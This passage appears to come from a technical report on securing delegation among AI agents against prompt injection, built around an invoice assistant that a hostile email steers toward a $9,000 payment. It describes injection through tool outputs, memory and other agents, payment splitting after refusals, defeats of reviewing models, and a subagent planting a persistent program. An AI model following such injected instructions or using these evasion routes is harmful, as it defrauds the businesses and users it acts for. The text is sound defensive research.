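Better training could still prevent many attacks, particularly by making supervisors less willing to pass on instructions they find in files. Claude Code's main agent already declined to pass them on in about two-thirds of attempts without review. Such refusals are useful protection, but they only make attacks less likely to succeed and don't limit what the agent can do.

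Training helps less once the harness has applied the wrong label, because a subagent that follows the ranking perfectly would still give a stranger's instruction the authority of a user's request. Making the subagent more obedient to user messages could even make such an attack more reliable. The subagent might still refuse an obviously harmful task, but it would be less likely to refuse a payment to a supplier, which looks like ordinary work.

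The harness handles every message, so it can keep accurate records of where text came from. It can also ask the accounts employee for approval directly and store her answer where no agent can write. The payment specialist would then not have to rely on the supervisor's claim that the employee had agreed.

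## Granting a subagent only part of an authority

A stored approval protects the company only if it records what the employee approved. An approval recorded only as "Pay the supplier" could cover payments of any amount, any number of times, through any agent the supervisor picks. A grant gives an agent stated privileges with limits, and those limits determine how much harm the agent can do if it is misled.

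A supervisor that delegates work often has to pass on part of its own grant. Attenuation requires that this part be no wider than the original. Software has to compare the two grants to check this, so both need the same list of limits.

### Comparing two grants

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a policy check that makes this comparison. Each of its grants names a holder and records whether anyone has revoked it. The rest of the grant limits five things:

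- the purpose of the work
- the data the agent may handle, identified by labels such as "confidential contract"
- the operations it may perform, such as reading or sending
- the destinations the data may reach
- the depth, meaning how many more times agents may pass the grant on.

The prototype has no expiry time, but a company could add one. With that addition, a parent's grant *p* can give rise to a child's grant *c* only if:

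- purpose(c) falls within purpose(p)
- data(c) ⊆ data(p)
- operations(c) ⊆ operations(p)
- destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p)
- expiry(c) ≤ expiry(p)
- depth(c) < depth(p)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Purposes are names with levels, so "invoices/summary/total" falls within "invoices/summary". An agent whose grant has a depth of zero cannot pass anything on.

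Suppose the accounts employee asks for the monthly summary at 2 pm, and the harness gives the supervisor a grant for that task. The supervisor then requests a grant for the code runner. The table shows one request the rule permits and one it forbids.

| Limit | Supervisor's grant | Permitted request | Refused request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | invoices/summary | invoices/summary/total | invoices/summary/total |
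| Data | The month's invoices, their payment status | The month's invoices | The month's invoices |
| Operations | Read, calculate, write | Calculate, write | Calculate, write |
| Destinations | Reply to the employee, temporary workspace | Temporary workspace | Temporary workspace, file-conversion website |
| Expiry | 5 pm | 2.10 pm | 2.10 pm |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The harness rejects the request because of the website, before the code runner starts. It does so whether a hostile email suggested the website or the supervisor simply wanted to open a damaged invoice.

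The purpose limit is weaker than it looks, because an agent states the purpose of its own action and the software can't verify it. In DelegateGuard, an agent gains nothing by stating a false purpose, but only because the limits on data and destinations still apply.

A grant of this kind also permits every combination of its entries. The supervisor's grant lets it write payment statuses to the temporary workspace, even if the employee wanted them only in the reply. To prevent that, the harness would have to issue two separate grants.

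Spending limits need an additional check because the rule compares each subagent only with its parent. A supervisor with a $1,000 spending limit could give three subagents $1,000 each without breaking the rule, and together they could spend $3,000. A limit on the total works only if the harness or the accounts system keeps a running total of their combined spending.

### How well DelegateGuard worked

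Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five kinds of office work, including email sorting, contract summaries and code review. They placed hostile instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The instructions told a subagent to send data to an outside destination, create a wider grant or keep working after someone had revoked its grant. The test included 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate action.

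DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that the software follows its own rules, since every attack openly requested something the grant did not allow. A larger run on 517,401 emails from the Enron archive also produced no errors, but it too shows only that the software follows its rules.

The researchers then gave the hostile instructions to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are poor evidence of how newer models would behave, but the blocking does not depend on the model.

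A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the subagent's grant. The researchers compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
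| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks occurred in code review, where the subagent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores a message's content and volume has this weakness. If a harmless comment and one containing a secret have the same sender, labels and destination, such a check must permit both or block both. Only a check that examines content can tell them apart. The monitor in this test did so crudely and also blocked most of the legitimate work.

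DelegateGuard did not leak less than the fixed list of destinations, which is much simpler. But it blocked all ten further cases that the fixed list allowed. In five of these, a subagent tried to act after the supervisor's task had been cancelled. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

The five wrong-data results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the design, the software that fetches the data attaches the labels, and agents cannot remove them. But the tested version relies on the labels an agent declares for its own action. An agent that declares none passes the data check, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

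In longer runs, the Qwen model could respond to a refusal and try again. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. Those nine were all in code review. All 45 runs without an attack completed their tasks.

For anyone setting up such a system, the most useful result is that attenuation cannot correct a first grant that is too broad. It only keeps subagents within that grant, from which all the others derive. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the first grant, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded, and the other 15 failed only because they used revoked grants.

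### Making a grant tamper-evident

DelegateGuard keeps its grants in a table that agents cannot edit, which works well when one harness runs everything. If the agents or services belong to different companies, the grant may have to be sent with the request. The receiving service then needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the grant.

#### Macaroons and chained signatures

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons depend on a message authentication code (MAC), a short value calculated from a secret key and a piece of text. Nobody can calculate the value without the key, and the value does not reveal the key.

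Suppose the accounts system has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. The restrictions on it, called caveats, are c₁, c₂ and so on. The chain of signatures is:

s₀ = MAC(K, id)

sᵢ = MAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Each signature is the key for computing the next one. The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable form, and only the last signature.

For example, the accounts system might give the supervisor a macaroon with one caveat, which limits it to looking up payment records. The supervisor adds a second caveat, "this month's invoices only", uses s₁ to calculate s₂, and sends the narrower macaroon to the payment specialist. The specialist could add a third caveat in the same way, but it would need s₁ to remove the second, and it cannot work out s₁ from s₂. When the specialist makes a request, the accounts system recalculates the whole chain from *K*, compares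 the result with s₂ and checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

A valid macaroon proves that the accounts system issued the original and that nobody has removed or altered a caveat since. But anyone who copies an ordinary macaroon can use it, so the harness should keep macaroons out of a model's context, where a prompt injection could cause the agent to send them elsewhere.

Nor does a valid macaroon prove that the supervisor narrowed it before passing it on. The specialist also can't check whether a macaroon is genuine, since that takes the secret key, and anyone with the key could rewrite the caveats. (Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this problem.)

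Another kind of caveat requires fresh proof from a separate service, such as proof that the user has logged in as Bob. The service supplies this proof as a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds or minutes. Only Bob can then use the first macaroon, even if it passes through many intermediaries.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest building tokens for subagents on macaroons or a similar design. In one of their examples, the token would let a subagent read a single project folder and do nothing else. The example is illustrative, and they have not tested it.

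#### Token exchange and the record of actors

*RFC 8693* defines a standard way to exchange one access token for another. It extends OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. The application sends an authorization server a token representing the person it is working for, and can add a second token representing whoever will act for that person. The server applies its own policy and may return a token for a particular service, with narrower permissions than the original.

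The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation. With impersonation, the token would identify only the employee, so the accounts system could not detect that an agent was acting for her. With delegation, the token also identifies the agent in a field called "act", which can contain further "act" fields for earlier agents in the delegation chain. An investigator could then distinguish a payment the employee made herself from one the payment specialist made for her.

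If the authorization server has signed such a token, the signature proves that the server issued it for that employee and that agent, but not that she approved a particular payment. Nor does it prove that the new token is narrower than the old one, because the standard leaves this to the server's policy. A token for several permissions at several services covers every combination of permission and service, as DelegateGuard's grants do. Revoking the old token may leave the new one valid, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them.

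The list of earlier agents is weaker evidence than the names of the employee and the current agent. The standard treats earlier agents as background information, not as a basis for access decisions. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the list over several exchanges. The rules they propose were still a draft in June 2026. According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an attacker could combine entries from two genuine tokens into a history that never happened, unless the system signs every step separately.

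### Must a supervisor hold its specialists' privileges?

Attenuation has an awkward consequence. If every specialist's grant must be part of the supervisor's grant, the supervisor must hold everything that any specialist needs:

Grant(supervisor) ⊇ ⋃ Grant(specialist)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for agent systems that adopts this strict version of the rule, and DelegateGuard enforces it. Under this version, the invoice supervisor would need the right to send payments, even though it reads email from strangers and is easy to mislead, and this would make it the most dangerous agent in the system to compromise.

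There are still good reasons for the strict rule. A supervisor that can instruct the payment specialist can already reach payments, so adding that right to its grant may not give it any more power. Listing the right also makes the danger visible, because a reviewer can read the supervisor's grant instead of tracing every route through its subagents. And software can enforce the rule by comparing each child's grant with its parent's, which needs no other information about the system.

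But letting only the specialist use the payment right adds two protections that reach does not capture. An attacker who steals the supervisor's credential cannot make payments with it, and an attacker who misleads the supervisor still has to get the order past the specialist, which sometimes refuses. The strict rule gives up both protections unless the harness withholds every payment tool from the supervisor.

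#### Granting a privilege directly to the specialist

The employee could instead give the payment right to the specialist herself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a system in which a user can delegate to several agents, so the supervisor need not be in between. For a resource *o*, such as the accounts system, the agents with access are:

Allowed(o) = InScope(o) ∩ Chain(o)

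InScope(*o*) is the set of agents with an active session in *o*'s part of the organisation. Chain(*o*) is the set of agents that a user with access to *o* has delegated to, directly or through other agents. The warehouse worker could not get a payment made this way, because he is not allowed to order payments and the chain must start with someone who is.

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation:

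| Type | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything the user may do |
| Scoped | Only some of the user's actions, or only on some resources |
| Conditional | Act only in stated circumstances, such as within one region |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on only a fixed number of times |
| Temporal | Act only during a stated period |
| Group | Act only if several people approve |

The employee could combine a scoped and a temporal delegation to let the payment specialist make one payment of $1,200 to a named supplier before 5 pm. For larger sums, the company could use a group delegation that also requires a manager's approval. In either case, the supervisor would have no right to make payments.

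The drawback is that somebody has to know in advance which specialists the task will need. If the supervisor discovers halfway through that a supplier's address is out of date, it must stop and ask the employee to authorise another specialist. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such halts at certain points in long chains of delegation, unless an agent takes on full liability for everything further down. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reviewing them.

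#### Passing on a privilege without being able to use it

A supervisor could also have the right to give payment access to a specialist but no right to make payments. This requires two sets for each agent: Use(a), the actions that *a* may perform, and Pass(a), the actions that *a* may allow others to perform. For a child *c*, the rule becomes:

Use(c) ⊆ Pass(a)

Pass(c) ⊆ Pass(a)

The strict rule is the special case where Use(a) and Pass(a) are the same. For the invoice supervisor, payments would be in Pass but not in Use.

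Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar called meta-permissions, which determine what permissions an agent may grant to others. But they address the opposite problem, where an agent is competent to use a permission but not to judge whether another agent deserves it. Such an agent would have the permission in Use but not in Pass, and might have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer. They otherwise keep to the strict rule that an agent may pass on only a subset of its own authority.

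The rules in *Overlaying Governance* appear to let a supervisor pass on access it cannot use, although Ibrahim and Li write that authority must narrow along a chain. Suppose the employee delegates to the supervisor, which delegates to the payment specialist. Both agents are then in Chain for the accounts system. If only the specialist has a session there, only it gets access. The protection depends on who can open a session, since a supervisor that could open one would also gain access.

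Macaroons could support the same arrangement. The accounts system could issue the supervisor a macaroon with a caveat requiring its user to prove that they are the payment specialist. The supervisor could narrow the macaroon and forward it, but could not use it without that proof. Birgisson and colleagues describe the mechanism for people and cloud services, so applying it to subagents extends their work.

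In any version, the right to pass on a privilege has to specify which agents may receive it. Otherwise the supervisor could give payment access to a subagent it launched and instructed itself.

#### The three arrangements in the invoice assistant

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay one invoice for $1,200. A hostile email then leads the supervisor to attempt a $9,000 payment to a different supplier.

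| | Supervisor holds the payment right | Employee grants it to the specialist | Supervisor can only pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant covers any payment | The supervisor can pay the $9,000 itself if it has a payment tool | The payment goes through if the specialist obeys | The payment goes through if the specialist obeys |
| The grant covers only the $1,200 payment | The $9,000 payment fails | The $9,000 payment fails | The $9,000 payment fails |
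| An attacker steals the supervisor's credential | The attacker can make any payment the grant covers | The attacker cannot pay with it | The attacker cannot pay with it |
| The task needs another specialist | The supervisor can authorise one within its own grant | The employee must authorise one | The supervisor can authorise one of the named recipients |

The breadth of the grant matters more than who holds it. If the grant covers any payment, moving it from the supervisor to the specialist helps against a stolen credential and gives the specialist a chance to refuse, but a determined attacker may still succeed. If the grant covers only the payment the employee asked for, even the strict rule limits the damage to that payment.

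The narrow grant must also limit the number of payments, or the supervisor could have the same $1,200 paid repeatedly. DelegateGuard's grants have no such limit. Tomašev and colleagues point to AP2, a protocol in which a signed mandate authorises an agent to spend money and can cap the possible loss.

Direct grants seem the best choice for payments, because the employee knows in advance that she wants a payment made and a mistake is expensive. When it is harder to predict which specialists a task will need, it makes sense to give the supervisor rights that it can pass on but not use. The strict rule is adequate when the supervisor needs the privilege for its own work, as with reading the month's invoices.

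### A ceiling set by the owner of the data

When a subagent handles another company's data, that company may want a say in what the subagent is allowed to do, alongside the principal and the supervisor. For businesses that exchange customs documents, Lee and Lee (2026) propose in *Subjects, Not Authors* that the owner of a document set a ceiling on the authority of every subagent that handles it. The receiving company's main agent may give a subagent less authority than the ceiling allows, but not more.

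The paper's example is a certificate of origin, which states where goods come from. The main agent may read the public trade facts, such as the country and customs code, and the commercial details, such as the declared value. It sees the names of the companies involved only in anonymised form. The owner sets a lower ceiling for subagents, which may read only the public trade facts, only for customs clearance, and may not delegate further. A subagent can therefore check the customs code but cannot look up the company receiving the goods.

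Under ordinary attenuation, that second subagent could not have obtained the company's real name either, because the main agent has no right to it. The ceiling changes the outcome when a subagent asks for the declared value. The main agent may read that value and, under attenuation alone, could give the subagent the same access, but the owner's ceiling forbids this.

In this design, each subagent presents a signed record of its identity and of the agents above it. A central policy check then looks up what the owner's agreement allows, rather than reading rights from a token the subagent carries. The check counts the signatures to determine the subagent's depth in the hierarchy, so the subagent cannot misreport it. Lee and Lee have not tested this part of their design.

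Lee and Lee tested a weakness that affects any grant based on data labels. In a simulation, they made 90 changes to an agreement and its labels. Six of these only moved a field to a different sensitivity class. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but an automatic filter that checks the agreement's text for risky changes missed them. An agent that can relabel data can therefore widen a grant without editing it. Lee and Lee would send every relabelling to human reviewers.

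A ceiling limits what a subagent can obtain from the system, but not what its parent tells it. The main agent can read the declared value and copy it into the subagent's task message. Similarly, the invoice supervisor can paste payment records into the code runner's instructions even if every grant in the chain is correctly attenuated.

Lee and Lee acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. DelegateGuard partly addresses it by treating a message to another agent as a transfer of data, which the sender's grant must permit. It could stop the supervisor from pasting payment records into a message if they still carried their label. But if the supervisor described the records in its own words, the label might be lost, and the tested version of DelegateGuard would accept the supervisor's claim that the message contained nothing sensitive.

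## Checking privileged actions while subagents run

A grant protects the company only if a policy check compares each action with the grant before the action takes effect. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's own judgement as a useful first filter but want independent software to make the final decision. That software needs reliable information about each request, but agents often lose it when they hand work to one another.

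### What a payment check must know

Suppose a hostile email makes the invoice supervisor order a $9,000 payment while the accounts employee is waiting for her summary. Surapani and colleagues describe an almost identical case. The supervisor passes the order to a finance subagent without specifying that the task was read-only, and the subagent's tool sends the payment under a valid login. The accounts system can confirm who is calling but can't detect that an email prompted the call.

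To refuse this payment and still allow genuine ones, a check needs to know several things:

| Information | In this case | Where the harness can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Original principal | The accounts employee | Her login session |
| Task | A read-only summary | A record made when she sent the request |
| Chain of agents | Supervisor, then payment specialist | Its own record of calls and launches |
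| Origin of the data | An email from outside the company | A label attached when an agent opened the email |
| Action | $9,000 to a particular account | The tool call |
| Current permission | No payment allowed | The grant as it stands now |

None of this should come from the supervisor's message, which may repeat whatever the email claimed.

The check needs only the principal's identity to stop the warehouse worker, but to stop the $9,000 payment it also needs the employee's request, which was only for a summary. It uses the chain of agents to determine whose grants to examine.

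The origin of the data matters when the request is genuine but an attacker has changed a detail. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls using only the user's request. A homeowner asked a smart-home agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to that message, so the agent gave the wrong person access, even though it took only the steps the homeowner had asked for. An email with false bank details for a real supplier would exploit the same weakness. The invoice assistant could prevent this by taking account numbers only from the supplier register.

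### Where the check sits

Surapani and colleagues list six places for a check. Each gives it a different view of the request:

| Place | What the check can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and the details of the call | Calls that take another path |
| In the part of the harness that runs the agents | The task, its steps and the subagents involved | Calls made outside that harness |
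| Around a single tool | The details of the call | Hidden side effects |
| At a gateway in front of a tool server | Credentials and the resource requested | What the user asked for |
| At the edge of the sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | The purpose of the action |
| Inside the service that acts | Every request that reaches it | Usually everything about the caller except the login |

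A payment should probably go through two checks. The harness can compare the request with the task and the chain of agents, then attach a signed approval for that one payment. The accounts system can refuse any payment without that approval, including one from an agent that bypassed the harness.

### After a refusal

A supervisor might persuade a specialist by repeatedly rewording its request, but this won't work on a fixed rule. The supervisor can still try a different action, such as splitting the $9,000 into smaller payments or sending the order through another subagent. The harness should therefore count refusals over the whole task, not just for one specialist, and pause the work after a few.

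The check can also send a request to a person for review. Surapani and colleagues suggest doing this only for high-risk actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, while low-risk reads need only a narrow credential and a log entry. To avoid careless approvals, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known bad requests among the real ones to measure how many the reviewers catch.

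### SEAgent's labels and rules

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to apply checks across several agents. It is a mandatory access control system, meaning agents cannot opt out of its rules. From the user's request to the final answer, it keeps a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for a path that matches a rule.

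The rules depend on labels. A tool's labels describe its target (local, external or physical), the type of action (read, write or execute) and the action's sensitivity. Two more labels record whether the data it returns is personal and whether that data comes from a trusted source. Databases have only these last two labels. Agents have only one label, for whether they come from a verified source.

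The researchers tested four rules, which block:

- a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity that follows the reading of untrusted external material
- an email that follows the reading of highly sensitive personal data
- any action above low sensitivity that follows a search of an untrusted database
- any action above low sensitivity that an untrusted agent takes or prompts another agent to take.

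In the invoice assistant, the rule on external material would block the $9,000 payment. It could also stop the supervisor from having a damaged invoice uploaded to a conversion website, because the rule applies even without an attacker. But it would also block the $1,200 payment that the employee wants, since its details come from an email too. The graph shows that an email reached the supervisor before the payment, but not whether the email or the employee prompted the payment.

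A company could change the rule so that SEAgent asks the user instead of refusing. The user can then refuse, allow the action once or always allow the same pattern. Choosing "always" adds a permanent exception that overrides the original rule, so an employee who chose it for the $1,200 payment might let a later hostile email trigger the same pattern.

SEAgent has no label for what a user is entitled to do. It keeps each user's history separate, which prevents one user from planting instructions in another's session. But none of the four rules would stop the warehouse worker from ordering a payment that required no email or untrusted database. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so a forgotten rule can let an unauthorized action through. Forgetting an entry in a grant only prevents some useful work, because a grant forbids anything it does not list.

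### How many attacks SEAgent stopped

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in its own compartment under a central planner. They used two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which plant hostile instructions in tool outputs. They also adapted InjecAgent to plant the instructions in a database the agent searches. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with ranges where they reported several kinds of harm separately.

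| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7.2 to 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.3 to 46.1 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database read by the planner | 49.7 to 80.0 | 43.0 to 54.6 | 0 |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database read in a compartment | 49.7 to 80.0 | 3.3 to 5.9 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

On the InjecAgent benchmark, SEAgent's rules blocked actions about as often as attacks had succeeded without a defence. The models evidently still attempted the harmful actions, and the rules stopped them.

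The zeros are weaker evidence of future performance, because the researchers wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind. One rule names the email tool, and InjecAgent's data-theft attacks send the stolen data by email. The results also depend on whether the labels are correct. A language model proposed the labels, and people then checked them.

The evidence is thinnest for attacks that pass through another agent. Ji and colleagues found no large set of tests for these, so they worked through one case. A user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source, and its hidden instructions make it ask a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocks this action because the path to it begins with an untrusted agent. If the browsing agent were trustworthy but had read a hostile web page, the rule on external material should block the same action.

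### The cost in completed tasks and time

Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of tasks that require one or more tools, to measure the effect on ordinary work. They rewrote each conversation as a single request and measured how many tool calls were correct, including their details.

| Tools needed | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% correct, 10.8 seconds | 54.0%, 22.0 seconds | 74.7%, 9.0 seconds |
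| Two | 79.3%, 10.4 seconds | 37.3%, 34.1 seconds | 71.3%, 11.2 seconds |
| Three or more | 63.4%, 15.5 seconds | 37.3%, 64.4 seconds | 67.9%, 12.8 seconds |

Rules that can only block actions should not make a model more accurate, so the small gains probably reflect variation between runs. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent both errors but also remove a protection, since anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages.

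SEAgent had more difficulty with the original conversations. To keep hostile text from remaining in context, it clears every agent's context after each round and uses a model to retrieve earlier material that seems relevant. With this feature on, average accuracy was 68.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for the undefended agent. Accuracy on two-tool tasks fell further, from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent, though Ji and colleagues call the average difference modest. Average time rose from about two seconds to between three and six.

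They also ran SEAgent on travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five. Its completion rate was slightly higher than an undefended system's on the travel tasks and about 11 percentage points higher on the mortgage tasks. But the researchers did not apply labels or rules in this test, so it shows only that the memory feature did not harm teamwork, not how much legitimate delegation the rules would block. The decision software took only three to six milliseconds to run on average.

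### A registry of what each subagent may do

Cai and colleagues propose a simpler check, based on a subagent's role instead of the information it has received. When a supervisor launches a subagent, it records two lists in a central registry: the tools and services allowed for the subagent's role, and the allowed operations, such as launching or stopping agents. A separate check then intercepts every call and refuses anything not on the relevant list.

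The registry also forbids a parent from giving a child anything the parent lacks, a limit missing from the researchers' formal model of spawning. This limit could conflict with the role list. If a role includes the accounts login but the parent lacks it, the registry must either refuse the launch or give the child less than its role allows, and Cai and colleagues do not say which.

Their soundness theorem states that, for every subagent *b*:

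Access(b) ⊆ Registered(b)

Access(b) is the set of tools and services that *b* can actually use, and Registered(b) is the set listed for its role. The theorem makes the same claim about launching and stopping agents. Cai and colleagues give no proof, but the result follows almost directly if two assumptions hold:

- every call passes through the check
- nobody can alter the registry or get round its decision.

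The four OpenClaw flaws show how easily the first assumption can fail, since one forgotten launch path was enough to create a subagent outside its limits. The theorem also does not cover the main agent, which in the invoice assistant is the supervisor that reads strangers' email.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a subagent stays within its role. Sending payments is part of the payment specialist's role, so the registry would permit the $9,000 payment. The registry would be more useful against subagents that have tools they do not need. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a subagent with an unrelated job ran a disguised program and set it to start again at the next login. A registry entry without shell access would have prevented this. The researchers report no tests of the registry or of their proposed memory controls.

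### Fixed rules and reviewing models

A harness can instead have a second model review each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's automatic review. The second model can notice problems that no rule covers, such as a script that is described as tidying up files but would delete them. But researchers have repeatedly defeated model-based defences, either by tuning an input to get past them or by planting instructions that the defending model follows.

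The table shows how each kind of check would probably respond in the invoice assistant. These are expectations, not test results.

| Proposed action | Fixed rules | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $9,000 during a read-only summary | Refuse, if the rules include the task | Probably refuse, unless it mistakes the supervisor's message for the employee's approval |
| Upload an invoice to an unlisted website | Refuse | Might allow it as a reasonable way to open the file |
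| Run a script that deletes files in the workspace | Allow, if the sandbox permits deletion | Might recognise the harm by reading the script |
| Pay a genuine supplier's invoice into an attacker's account | Allow, unless a rule covers where the account number came from | Might notice the change if it can see the supplier register |

Tests of Codex by He and colleagues suggested that a reviewing model's usefulness depends on what the harness shows it. The reviewer should see the user's actual request and the code, with a clear label on anything another agent wrote.

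A reviewing model may also share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. They advise using different models for the agents and for the reviewer, which makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

Fixed rules take far less computing time than content-screening models. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that its rule-based check takes about 2.6 microseconds per decision. A full check by the content-screening models in a commercial product takes about 190 milliseconds, roughly 70,000 times as long. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two checks do different jobs and both figures come from the company that sells the product. For most companies, the main burden of fixed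 rules will be the staff time needed to write them, maintain the labels and deal with mistaken refusals.

Rules and a reviewing model can work together if the rules come first. The model could then check the actions that the rules permit and refuse any of them or refer them to a person. It should not be able to allow an action that the rules refuse, because an attacker who fooled the model could then bypass the rules too.

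### What existing frameworks enforce

Developers who use a popular framework may assume it already includes such checks. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default settings of the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They judged each against eight requirements, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. They also assessed nine standards for identity and delegation, including MCP again.

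The table gives their findings. The last column counts the standards they consider to meet each requirement directly and excludes those that meet it only in part.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP | Standards, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | No | Partly | 3 |
| Narrow authority at each handover | No | No | 2 |
| Tie a credential to its holder | No | Partly | 3 |
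| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes | 5 |
| Replace keys regularly | No | Unclear | 1 |
| Spread a withdrawal of permission quickly | No | Unclear | 0 |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | No | Unclear | 0 |
| Decide outside the model | No | Partly | 3 |

Three entries are marked "unclear" because two of the paper's tables conflict. In one, MCP gets partial credit for replacing keys and withdrawing permission but none for record-keeping. In the other, it gets partial credit for record-keeping but none for the other two.

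Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and saw it carry out a tool call outside the agent's scope. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specifications for MCP and the other standards. Their finding about the three frameworks is plausible, especially since a separate audit they cite reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. However, the finding applies to default settings, and developers can add the missing checks. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

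Dantuluri and Sundi combined several of the standards' methods in a small program that sits between agents and tools. In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker who controlled one subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential. The program also rejected 200,000 forged credentials. A stolen credential worked when the attacker could also impersonate the agent that held it, so the design depends on identifying agents reliably. The researchers' company, VotalAI, sells a product in this area and has not released the program, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

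They also report that the program blocks confused deputy attacks, which they define as an agent using legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. That claim is too broad, because the program can block such an attack only when the agent hasn't been granted permission for the action.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025 and an updated report on agent security and governance in June 2026. Dantuluri and Sundi describe OWASP's publications as catalogues of risks and frameworks for governance. A company can use them to decide what to check for, but it still has to build or configure the checks.

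### Tracing a payment back to a person

None of the nine standards directly provides a complete record of what agents did. Without one, an investigator may find a valid login for every step of a payment and still be unable to tell who wanted the payment made. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid login but no clear originator more dangerous than one with no login, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

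Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity, not just each type of agent. If the invoice supervisor launches three code runners and one uploads an invoice, a log that records only "code runner" cannot show which one did it or what instructions it had. Each identity should also link to a named person responsible for that agent. If several people use the same assistant, the log has to record who made each request. Agents should have their own logins instead of using an employee's.

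For each privileged action, the log should contain:

- the user's original request
- the chain of agents and the grant in force at the time
- the details of the call and what the tool returned
- the decision of the policy check and the rule behind it
- the source of any data that influenced the action.

Reid and colleagues would also log how each agent interpreted what it received. The log could show that the supervisor read "please settle the attached" in an email as an order from the employee. But the interpretation comes from the model and may not accurately describe why the agent acted.

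Agents should not be able to edit these records, or an attacker who took over an agent could erase the evidence. According to Surapani and colleagues, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified audit trail integrity as a gap and called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A complete log will also contain copies of invoices, payment records and private messages, so the company has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

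Even a perfect log may not show a single cause of harm. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can result from several actions that were each reasonable. For example, one subagent might update a supplier's details from an email, another might approve the invoice and a third might pay it. The company should decide beforehand who is accountable for the whole process.

Surapani and colleagues explain that a model decides which actions an approved task requires, so a log cannot prove that a person intended a particular result.

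### Withdrawing permission during a task

Suppose the employee approves a payment at 2 pm and cancels it at 2.05, while the payment specialist's grant lasts until 2.10. A check made only when the specialist starts would let the payment through. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permission again at every privileged action, especially after a handover, a delay or a retry. They add that withdrawing permission should interrupt agents that are already working.

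Both measures are necessary. Checking the grant again prevents the next payment, but the specialist could continue to work with payment records it has already read. Interrupting the specialist stops that work, but the interruption may arrive just after the specialist has sent a payment request. The accounts system should therefore check the grant immediately before it sends the money.

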